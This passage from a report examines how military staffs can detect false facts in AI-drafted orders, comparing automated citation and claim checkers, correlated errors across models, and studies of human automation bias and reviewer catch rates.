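Another check is to ask the model to quote its source. The Marine training course that lists ten kinds of citation error also teaches a five-step protocol, and allows about five minutes for a document with three citations:

1. List every citation in the draft.
2. In a fresh conversation, ask the model to quote each cited paragraph word for word, or to admit that it cannot.
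3. Look up each paragraph in the official library and compare the text.
4. Check that the edition is current.
5. Check that whoever issued the rule has the power the draft claims.

The second step gives only a hint, since a model that can invent a paragraph number can also invent the paragraph. It is more useful if the manual is on file, because software can then search it for an exact match to the quoted words. If the model can't produce a real citation, the course tells Marines to question the claim itself and never to guess the right paragraph number.

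The course also suggests giving the same list to GenAI.mil and Ask Sage as a quick extra screen. If the two quotations differ, at least one is wrong, but matching quotations may both be wrong because the models behind the tools can share training text, especially public military orders. The course treats an identical false quotation as the most dangerous outcome, and only the lookup in step 3 can expose it.

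A second checker helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's. Suppose each of two models misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 4% of errors get past both. If the second model misses 90% of the errors the first one misses, 18% get past both, which is only slightly better than the 20% that get past one model alone.

Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, so when the vote was wrong, some model had usually given the right answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were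 more likely to share wrong answers if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so using two of the best models does not guarantee two independent answers.

A second model without documents is also a weak check because it can accept many unsupported claims. Zheng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8, judging claims without a search tool, accepted 69% of the unsupported claims in one test and 42% in another. Their own small model, which could search the web, accepted 42% and 36%.

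### HemingwAI

*HemingwAI* (Adams and Banerjee, 2026) describes a checker that ASRC Federal, a government contractor, built for military use and presented at the Naval Postgraduate School's 2026 acquisition research symposium. The tool can check the output of any language model and can run on a network with no outside connection. It splits an answer into claims, each stored as a triplet, retrieves passages for each from a reference collection, and labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. A small model then rates the whole answer for relevance, completeness and subjectivity. The user sees supported claims in green and contradicted ones in yellow, with links to the relevant page.

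The company tested HemingwAI on HaluBench, a set of about 15,000 questions with answers, reference passages and a verdict on each answer. In random runs of 100 questions, HemingwAI was 11–21% more accurate at spotting hallucinations than Llama 3.2 alone. Llama 3.2 is weak by 2026 standards, and it seems to have judged the answers without the reference passages that HemingwAI could search, so much of the gain may come from having the passages. Accuracy also combines missed errors with false alarms, so a staff cannot tell from it how many of each to expect.

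ASRC Federal's military experts then tried HemingwAI on a collection of Army manuals. In one test, a model compared how the 2022 and 2025 editions of FM 3-0 treat intelligence preparation. HemingwAI traced every claim to a source, and the experts confirmed the result. During a live demonstration, the model expanded PIR as "Productive Intelligence Requirement". HemingwAI flagged the error and linked to the paragraph with the right term, "Priority Intelligence Requirements" (the questions a commander most needs answered). The experts asked for links to exact pages because finding the supporting text in a manual of several hundred pages took too long.

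For another answer, HemingwAI verified 18 of 22 claims and displayed a confidence score of 81.8%, which is the share of claims with support, not the probability that the answer is right. The score weights all claims equally, so a wrong grid for friendly troops lowers it no more than an unsupported minor detail. A score of 100% can also mislead, because HemingwAI would mark an outdated claim as verified if an old manual in the collection supported it.

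Adams and Banerjee report strong agreement between the tool and the experts but do not count the errors the tool missed in the pilot. ASRC Federal built the tool, employed the experts and wrote the paper, so the results need an independent test.

### Missed errors and false alarms

Researchers have tested reference checkers more thoroughly than most other kinds of automatic checker. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five of them on 104 references, including 33 known to be faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. The tools misread references in PDF files, and the databases they searched were incomplete.

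In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested more checkers on a larger set of references. Claude Opus 4.7, working from memory, caught 90.6% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 15.4% of the good ones. Models that could search databases caught more errors but often raised more false alarms, because they tended to flag any paper missing from one database. The best system first looked up each reference with an ordinary program and passed only the unresolved ones to a model. It caught 99.0% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the good ones. The team developed the program alongside the test, so they treat that result as an upper limit.

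Checkers that rely on memory also flag new publications as suspicious. GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41% to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025. A staff that used such a model to check citations would get the most false alarms just after the Army issued a new manual.

In *HalluGuard* (2025), a small model compared each claim drawn from documents with the retrieved text. It caught 77.7% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the supported ones.

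The table applies these rates to an order with 200 facts, two of them wrong. The original tests used references, claims or whole answers, not military orders, so the numbers are only illustrative.

| Checker | Errors caught | Good items flagged | Flags in the order | Real errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' two-stage system | 99.0% | 3.7% | 9 | 2.0 |
| *HalluGuard* | 77.7% | 9.3% | 20 | 1.6 |
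| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 90.6% | 15.4% | 32 | 1.8 |
| Model as judge (Chen and colleagues) | 82.1% | about 29% | 59 | 1.6 |
| RefChecker | 97.0% | 50.7% | 102 | 1.9 |

With HalluGuard's rates, about 18 of the 20 flags would be false because real errors are rare. If each flag takes three minutes to check, the officer spends an hour on flags instead of ten hours checking all 200 facts. The chance that the order still contains an error falls from 87% to about 36%, assuming that errors are independent and the officer judges every flag correctly.

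Exact checks can shorten the list. Suppose software can look up 150 of the 200 facts, such as unit names, quantities, times, grids and publication numbers, and only 50 need a model's judgement. At the same 9.3% rate, the model would raise about five false alarms instead of 18. The lookups would also wrongly flag a few items, such as names in an unfamiliar format, but an officer can dismiss those at a glance.

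## How human reviewers catch errors and why they miss them

Officers have to judge what a checking program flags and find the errors it misses. They do this mostly through reviews that headquarters already ran before they had language models. These reviews catch some kinds of false fact reliably and others hardly at all.

### The checks a headquarters already has

Each section chief reads the paragraphs and annexes on their own subject. The staff compares the whole order with the one from the headquarters above, which Army planners call a crosswalk, and compares the order's paragraphs and annexes with each other, which they call reconciliation. After the order is issued, the commanders who received it brief it back, explaining what they understand their task to be and, later, how they intend to carry it out.

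The faulty Kelmer draft in the previous section had four errors: the wrong artillery battalion, a swapped grid reference, 14 Bradleys where only 11 were ready, and a manual paragraph that doesn't exist. The fire support officer talks to the right battalion every day and would probably notice the wrong one in the draft. Comparing the draft with the brigade's order would reveal the swapped grid reference if the order gives the bridge's position. Team B's commander knows how many vehicles are ready and would correct the figure when briefing back. The invented paragraph number could get through all three checks, because the engineers will clear the bridge the same way whether or not the citation is right, so nobody has a reason to open the manual.

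| Check | False facts it can expose | False facts it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Section chief's review | Unit names, quantities and weapon data in the chief's own field | Details the chief does not know by heart |
| Comparison with the higher order | Invented control measures, wrong times and boundaries | Facts the staff added itself, and errors in the higher order |
| Briefing back | A unit's own strength, position and movement time | Facts about the enemy or neighbouring units |
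| Intelligence sourcing standards | Invented sources, and judgements presented as reports | A wrong source, or a weak inference from real ones |

The briefing back also comes late. By the time Team B's commander reports 11 Bradleys, other units may have planned around 14.

The sourcing standards in the last row come from two directives that bind American intelligence agencies. Directive 203 requires analysts to make their statements traceable and to distinguish what a source reported from what they conclude. Directive 206 requires finished products to cite their sources so that a reader can look them up. Looking up the sources exposes a made-up report, because its citation matches no document, but it doesn't expose a bad inference from two genuine reports. The rules also work only if somebody checks the citations. The false report on the Chinese ship had the format of a standard report but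 had not gone through the checking that the format implies.

Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University argues that neither directive settles how to treat text from a model. In an article that the CIA (2026) published in its journal *Studies in Intelligence*, she writes that current tradecraft rules do not explain how to validate a machine's judgement or trace its influence on a product. She predicts that analysts with heavy workloads will accept AI text uncritically. Her proposals include marking which parts of a product came from AI, describing the prompts, and keeping logs for later review. The article contains no measurements.

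### Three controls proposed after Fort Polk

The captains whose brigade used AI at Fort Polk credit their section chiefs' training and discipline for catching the errors in the drafts, but they don't want other brigades to depend on that alone. In their Modern War Institute article, they call for a brigade to have a single source of truth, version control and a named validator for each class of product before it adopts AI. They write that a brigade without these controls is worse off than one that uses no AI.

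A single source of truth is one agreed place to look up each kind of fact. Without it, the logistics section's tool may use Monday's equipment table while the operations section's tool uses Tuesday's. Each draft will match a real record, so nobody can tell which is wrong.

Version control means every product has a number and a date, and everyone knows which version is current. If the attack moves from 0430 to 0530, the change has to reach the timeline, the artillery plan and every annex that mentions the hour. The captains used AI for this work, which takes much of an ordinary staff's effort. But a model that rewrites a paragraph to change the hour can also change a unit's name. A reviewer's approval therefore covers only the version the reviewer read, and software should show what has changed since.

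Naming a validator stops each officer from assuming that somebody else has checked. Accountability seems to matter in general, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among the factors that affect how much people over-rely on machines. But an operation order covers fuel, artillery, radio nets and the enemy, and no single officer knows all of them, so the validator may have to confirm that each section chief has checked the right version instead of checking every fact personally.

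The captains do not describe any trial comparing a staff that used these controls with one that did not. Their brigade also worked on an unclassified network with a steady connection and had more time to check than a headquarters under fire would have.

### Why errors get through

People often judge a text's accuracy by its quality. In a survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of the users who had encountered hallucinations said poor content was the main sign of one. A draft order with a wrong grid has no such sign. The Fort Polk captains call this problem "hidden confidence" because the model doesn't flag its errors or write less smoothly around them.

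A plausible first draft also shapes how people think afterwards. Wilcox and Metcalf describe a game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025, during a course for theater army staff officers. One team could use Scale AI's Donovan. The organisers discouraged the team from using it at the outset because of problems in an earlier game, but the team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but did not account for resource limits.

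Half an hour into play, the team realised that the plan would not work. One member still defended it, saying "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team's attachment to the plan delayed the necessary changes and almost made it lose the game. This attachment is an example of anchoring, the tendency of later judgements to stay close to a first answer. The player's remark is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it.

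The case is one team in one game, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. The flaw was a bad plan rather than an invented fact, but the same thing can happen with invented facts. A planner who has spent half an hour building a plan around 14 Bradleys has a motive to doubt the officer who reports 11.

Reviewers are worst at catching errors in subjects they don't know, which are also the subjects where they turn to AI most. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes the 2024–25 academic year at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, where a small number of students had a tool with a choice of language models in four of five planning exercises. Surveys and the vendor's usage data showed that they used it most early in planning, when a staff works out what its mission requires.

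Students were also more likely to use the tool outside their own specialty. An Army artillery officer was much keener on it when he was acting as a logistics or information planner than when he worked on artillery. In the last and largest exercise, many students had jobs that matched their experience, and they often found that the tool's output repeated what they already knew.

Chapa and Cantu see this as a sensible use of AI, because a model's general knowledge helps a novice more than an expert. The students knew that models hallucinate, and expecting only the basics from a tool is somewhat careful. But an artillery officer who can't write a fuel estimate unaided probably can't spot a wrong consumption rate in one either. Chapa and Cantu give no error counts, but if, for illustration, experts missed 10% of errors and novices missed 50%, equally accurate drafts would keep five times as many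 errors after a novice's review as after an expert's.

According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, non-specialist doctors and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than others do. People also defer more when an answer is harder to check. Reviewers of a draft staff product would therefore defer more on movement times than on unit names, which are easier to check.

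### Experiments on wrong advice

The best military experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), tests how people respond to wrong advice about pictures. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, each had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. A human analyst or an AI then gave an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadet could change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

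After adjustment for differences between the groups, cadets who received wrong AI advice changed their answer to match it in 8.3% of cases, compared with 18.2% for the public. Military training may explain the gap, but so may the three years between the surveys, during which AI became far more familiar. Cadets were also more likely to change their answer when the researchers described the AI as thoroughly tested (8.5%) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%), a habit that is useful only if such descriptions are true.

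Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 44% probably exaggerates this distrust, because the 516 trials behind it are about as many as all the easier trials with AI advice. They therefore seem to include trials in which cadets had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. In practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time without help.

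The cadets had two advantages over a staff officer working from an AI draft. They committed to an answer before they received the advice, and they could check the advice against a guide to the distinguishing features. The officer sees the machine's answer first, and the evidence needed to check it may be in another annex.

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tested 32 intelligence analysts on another visual task, telling real images from AI-generated ones, and found that training improved their performance. But recognizing that AI made an image is different from recognizing that a sentence is false, and a staff often already knows that AI wrote its draft.

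The closest match to staff review comes from medicine, where doctors edit AI drafts of replies to patients. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in 2025, in which 20 primary care doctors received 18 patient messages with drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct the errors adequately, and 35–45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited, as Epocrates reports. All but one of the doctors sent at least one faulty reply, according to Medical Economics' *pros and cons of ai patient portal messages*.

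Those results imply that qualified doctors working in their own field caught only 25–35% of the errors. Three-quarters of the doctors also thought the drafts were safe. The sample is small, and the doctors may have been less careful because a mistake would not have harmed a real patient.

Training in AI does not stop reviewers from missing errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Doctors whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those with error-free suggestions.

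Experience helps reviewers catch errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
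|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The design was artificial and the product was simulated, but a staff using a decent model would also get ten good answers in a row. The trust this builds can persist after the model becomes less accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias with machines that were always highly accurate than with machines whose accuracy varied.

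*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. Evidence of automation bias was much weaker in the studies where experts did something like their real job, and all four negative results came from such studies. By that reasoning, a section chief whose own soldiers will carry out the order should be more careful than an online worker. But the doctors in Biro's simulation were also doing a familiar job, and most of them missed the errors.

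The way a tool presents its output can make people more careful. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports a study in which 214 people reviewed AI-written plans for writing tasks, some with a planted error. Prompting people to examine the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not make the work feel harder. Combining several prompts may not have helped, and may even have done harm. For a staff, this favours putting one good question beside each paragraph, such as which record a number came from, over using a long checklist.

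### What a 90% catch rate leaves behind

Let *p* be the share of facts in a draft that are wrong and *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch. After review, *p*(1 − *c*) of the facts are still wrong. If *p* is 1% and *c* is 90%, that is one fact in 1,000. An order with 200 facts has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999^200) of containing at least one error.

| Share of errors caught | Average errors left in 200 facts | Chance of at least one |
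|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 87% |
| 30% | 1.4 | 75% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 63% |
| 70% | 0.6 | 45% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 99% | 0.02 | 2% |

The 30% row is close to the share of errors Biro's doctors caught. The 90% row has some support too. In *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from speech, clinically significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review, a drop of about 88%. A staff that wanted only a 5% chance of missing any errors would have to catch more than 97% of them. If errors cluster, the chance of missing any would usually be somewhat lower.

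A better model does not necessarily help if reviewers trust it more. Suppose a new model cuts *p* from 1% to 0.2%, but reviewers then catch only 50% of errors instead of 90%. The order still contains 0.2 errors on average.

A second reviewer, like a second checking model, adds little if both miss the same errors, and some errors are hard for everyone to see. Suppose 80% of errors are obvious and every reviewer catches them, while each reviewer has a 50% chance of catching any of the others. Each reviewer then catches 90% of errors overall, but the second finds only half of what the first missed. As a result, 5% of errors get past both, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

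| Reviewers | Errors missed, if all are equally hard | Chance of an error in the order | Errors missed, if one in five is hard | Chance of an error in the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 18% | 10% | 18% |
| Two | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Three | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 5% |

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently. On a real staff, the second reader may see the first one's initials and skim, or both may check the draft against the same superseded manual. Using different records makes their checks more independent. For example, one could compare the draft with the brigade's order while the other plots every grid on a map without seeing the first one's marks.

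*For the record* notes that omissions are difficult to spot because the reader has to notice what isn't there. If a model leaves out an order's only warning about a bridge's new load limit, every fact in the draft may still be true, and a reviewer who checks them one by one will approve it.

### Checking time

In an exercise at the Army's Command and General Staff College, 14 students took about five hours to do mission analysis in the usual way, while two students with AI agents took two hours, according to Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026). The pair spent an hour setting up the agents and an hour generating the products. The exercise organisers rated the AI version as 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams. They did not count factual errors in either version.

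Suppose the AI products contain 200 facts and each takes three minutes to check, as in the earlier example. Checking them all takes ten hours of work. If the two students share it, they finish after seven hours in total, two hours later than the 14-person staff. If all 14 share it, each spends 43 minutes checking, and the staff finishes in under three hours. AI therefore saves time here only if the people whose drafting it replaced are still available to check the products. The comparison is a little unfair to AI because the human products also need checking, although their writers have already looked up many of the facts once.

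Hospitals have measured how much time clinicians spend correcting AI drafts. *For the record* reports that software can draft a note of a 15-minute consultation in about a minute, and that clinicians in simulations then spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, which found that doctors can lose time correcting AI drafts.

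Longer products make the problem worse. A 20-page summary like those students produced in another exercise, with about 1,350 facts, would take one person 67 hours to check in full. A staff with two hours has to choose what to check. If errors in 40 of an order's 200 facts could get people killed, such as friendly positions, boundaries and timings, two hours is enough to check those 40. If reviewers caught 90% of the errors among them, there would still be about a 4% chance that one of the 40 was wrong.

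### People make such errors too

Staffs working without AI also get grid references and unit names wrong, so it is fair to ask whether AI drafts are worse than the ones they replace. The few human baselines available show people doing poorly. In the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment, only 48% of the options that people wrote were viable, Breaking Defense reported. However, that figure measures the quality of the plans, not whether the facts in them were correct.

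Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, gave 29 German soldiers 30 minutes to work with 50 news articles about the 2017 poison gas attack on Khan Shaykhun in Syria. Fourteen of them had an AI tool that could search, summarise and label the articles, and the other 15 had only keyword search. The researchers scored the soldiers' answers against those of seven experienced analysts, who had no time limit and took almost four hours on average.

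Under time pressure, the soldiers with AI scored higher than the unaided soldiers overall and on 20 of the 21 items. Their probability judgements were also closer to the experts'. The advantage was clearest on short factual questions, such as how many people were injured, and disappeared on questions that needed a longer argument.

The tool also made a type of error that a careful reader would not. It gave wrong answers to the two questions that had no positive answer, because it always found some passage that looked relevant. One of them asked which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, and the right answer was "None". Nitzl and colleagues do not report how many soldiers copied the wrong answers.

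People are about as ready to follow a human adviser as a machine. The West Point cadets changed their answers 6.1% of the time after a human analyst's advice and 6.5% after an AI's, a difference too small to be meaningful. Distrusting machines is not always safer. Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

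The paper on the staff college experiment concludes that a staff can guard against automation bias by treating AI output with the scepticism it applies to any staff recommendation. That may not be enough, because human drafts give a reviewer more clues to errors. An officer who doesn't know a bridge's load limit will often leave a blank or ask an engineer. A reviewer can also ask the officer where a number came from, and learns over time which colleagues are careless with grids. A model may fill the blank with a plausible figure and, if asked where it came from, make up a plausible source.

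No published study seems to count the false facts in orders that a staff wrote by hand, so nobody can say whether AI drafts contain more. Even that count would not show which drafts leave more errors in the orders troops receive, because that also depends on the share of errors reviewers catch. If people make four errors in 200 facts and reviewers catch 90% of them, 0.4 remain on average. If a model makes only two but its fluent writing lowers the catch rate to 70%, 0.6 remain.
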